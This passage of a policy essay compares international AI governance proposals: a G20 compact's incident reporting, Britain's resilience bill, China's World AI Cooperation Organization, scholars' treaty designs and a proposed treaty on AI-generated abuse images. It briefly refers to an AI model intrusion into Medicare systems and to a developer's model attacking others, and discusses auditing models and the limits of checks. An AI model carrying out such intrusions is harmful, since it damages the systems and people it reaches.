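| Stopping a dangerous model | The company fixes the problem | People can "step in", but the outline does not specify who |
| Penalties and prosecution | Nothing | Nothing |

The Compact's main improvement would be getting information to governments. If OpenAI had followed a reporting rule like the Compact's, Australia should have heard about the Medicare intrusion in August. But a rule that requires "quick" reporting is easy to evade, so the final text would need a deadline and a definition of an incident.

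Britain is willing to be much stricter at home. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours, cover data centres and increase fines. The bill focuses on protecting essential services, so it would not necessarily require a developer to report that its own model had attacked somebody else. It still follows the usual pattern, in which countries agree general principles internationally and set deadlines and fines in national law.

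The G20 could not easily do more, because it has no founding treaty, no permanent secretariat and no power to bind its members. Its ministers also stressed national sovereignty in a September 2026 statement. Governments that take that view might accept common standards for testing models, but they would probably resist giving foreign experts the right to enter laboratories.

National testers may therefore do most of the practical work. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The Prime Minister's Office has also offered its expertise to other countries and to the companies. This could help smaller governments a lot, since few can test a leading model. But the companies would decide whether to cooperate, and a British test result would not oblige another government to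 do anything.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has taken the more traditional route of founding an international organisation. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan among the signatories. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African countries among the founding members.

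WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Neither Xinhua nor Stan describes any provision for monitoring members, settling disputes or suspending a member. However, news reports of a signing ceremony are weak evidence of whether such provisions exist, and WAICO's powers cannot be inferred from its aims.

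The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea are not members of WAICO, so whatever its agreement provides, it has no authority over a test that an American company runs in California. If its members have accepted any binding duties, WAICO could matter more for China's own developers and for countries that might host foreign data centres.

Two rival groups of states could also make enforcement harder. A company that lost its licence in a country in one group might move to a country in the other, which might not recognise the first group's findings. The groups could reduce this risk without merging, for example by agreeing to share incident reports and answer each other's requests for evidence.

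### What legal scholars would give a central body

Jianyun Huang's article in Völkerrechtsblog, published eight days after the signing, makes an ambitious proposal under the name WAICO and does not describe the real organisation. Huang wants binding safety standards for high-risk uses of AI, with international monitoring of compliance and a procedure for settling disputes. Military AI would need separate treaties.

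Huang proposes building these powers gradually. States would first sign a general framework treaty, then add protocols with stricter duties as they reached agreement. A facility for evaluating advanced models could have its own protocol and voting rules but remain accountable to the governing council. An advisory council would give affected communities, developers and governments an equal voice.

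The Montreal Protocol came about this way, two years after a much looser framework convention. The states that most need inspecting may join the framework but refuse the protocols, as some have refused the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Huang also refers to "enforcing binding decisions" but lists no penalties, so it is unclear how WAICO would deal with a member that ignored it.

American lawyers also responded to the year's events. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) treat technology executives' warnings as a reason for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that rules can constrain the development and release of advanced models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

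Martin and Kelly's claim conflicts with Trump's view that outsiders would find it very hard to examine the models. Their claim is more convincing when a company cooperates. Transluce discovered intrusions that OpenAI had missed, and auditors can question staff and read logs without understanding everything inside a model. Trump's doubt is more justified if a company or government is hiding a project, because the technical checks for hidden projects are still unreliable.

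*The Urgent Need for a Global Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* (Cleenewerck de Kiev, Graydon and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for dividing the work, though for a different kind of harm. It proposes a treaty against AI-generated sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent. It cites an estimate that such material already uses the likenesses of at least 1.2 million children. Offenders can move a model or website to another country within hours, while a formal request for evidence from abroad takes much longer.

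Under the proposed treaty, a case would go through these stages:

1. A member of the public, a researcher or a campaign group sends an anonymous tip through an encrypted international channel. The tip might concern illegal images, or a company whose filters do not work.
2. An international office checks the tip. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime, the police organisation INTERPOL and an AI body might run this office together.
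3. The office passes the information to the national or international authorities responsible.
4. National police and regulators investigate, with help from a standing network for joint investigations.

A small secretariat would monitor how states carry out the treaty. Companies whose models exceed set capability thresholds would have to undergo regular independent assessments and keep logs that auditors can examine.

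The channel would solve a problem for people who report faulty AI products. Today they often have to use the company's own form, which may require an account and leave a record that a court can demand. Researchers may also fear prosecution, because someone who tests whether a model will produce illegal images could end up possessing one. Anonymity helps, but the treaty would protect researchers better if it also required states to exempt authorised testing from their criminal laws.

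Checking tips would give the international office more influence than its modest role suggests, because national authorities might never hear of a case if the office wrongly rejected the tip. The treaty should let people resubmit a rejected tip with more evidence.

The greatest weakness is national enforcement. Cleenewerck de Kiev and colleagues would let each state decide its own "enforcement intensity", as long as it met the treaty's core duties. A government could then assign one police officer to hundreds of tips. Few of the EU anti-fraud office's recommendations led to charges, and there is little reason to expect a better rate here without some pressure on governments. Requiring them to report back on each tip within, say, 60 days would at least show which ones were doing nothing.

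Child abuse images are probably the easiest subject for an arrangement like this. Most countries already punish people for making or sharing them, so police in two countries can often cooperate without first agreeing on what the crime is, whereas hardly any country has made it a crime to train a model above a compute threshold. The proposed treaty would also make a person's face and voice a form of intellectual property. That proposal is much more contested and could delay agreement on the rest.

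Huang disagrees with Cleenewerck de Kiev and colleagues mainly about who should make the final decisions. Huang wants an organisation that can make binding decisions for its members. The abuse-material treaty would bind states to core rules but let them decide how hard to pursue each case. National discretion is worth accepting for crimes that most governments already want to punish, because it helps get more countries to join. It is much riskier for advanced AI, where a government may want to shield its own developers.
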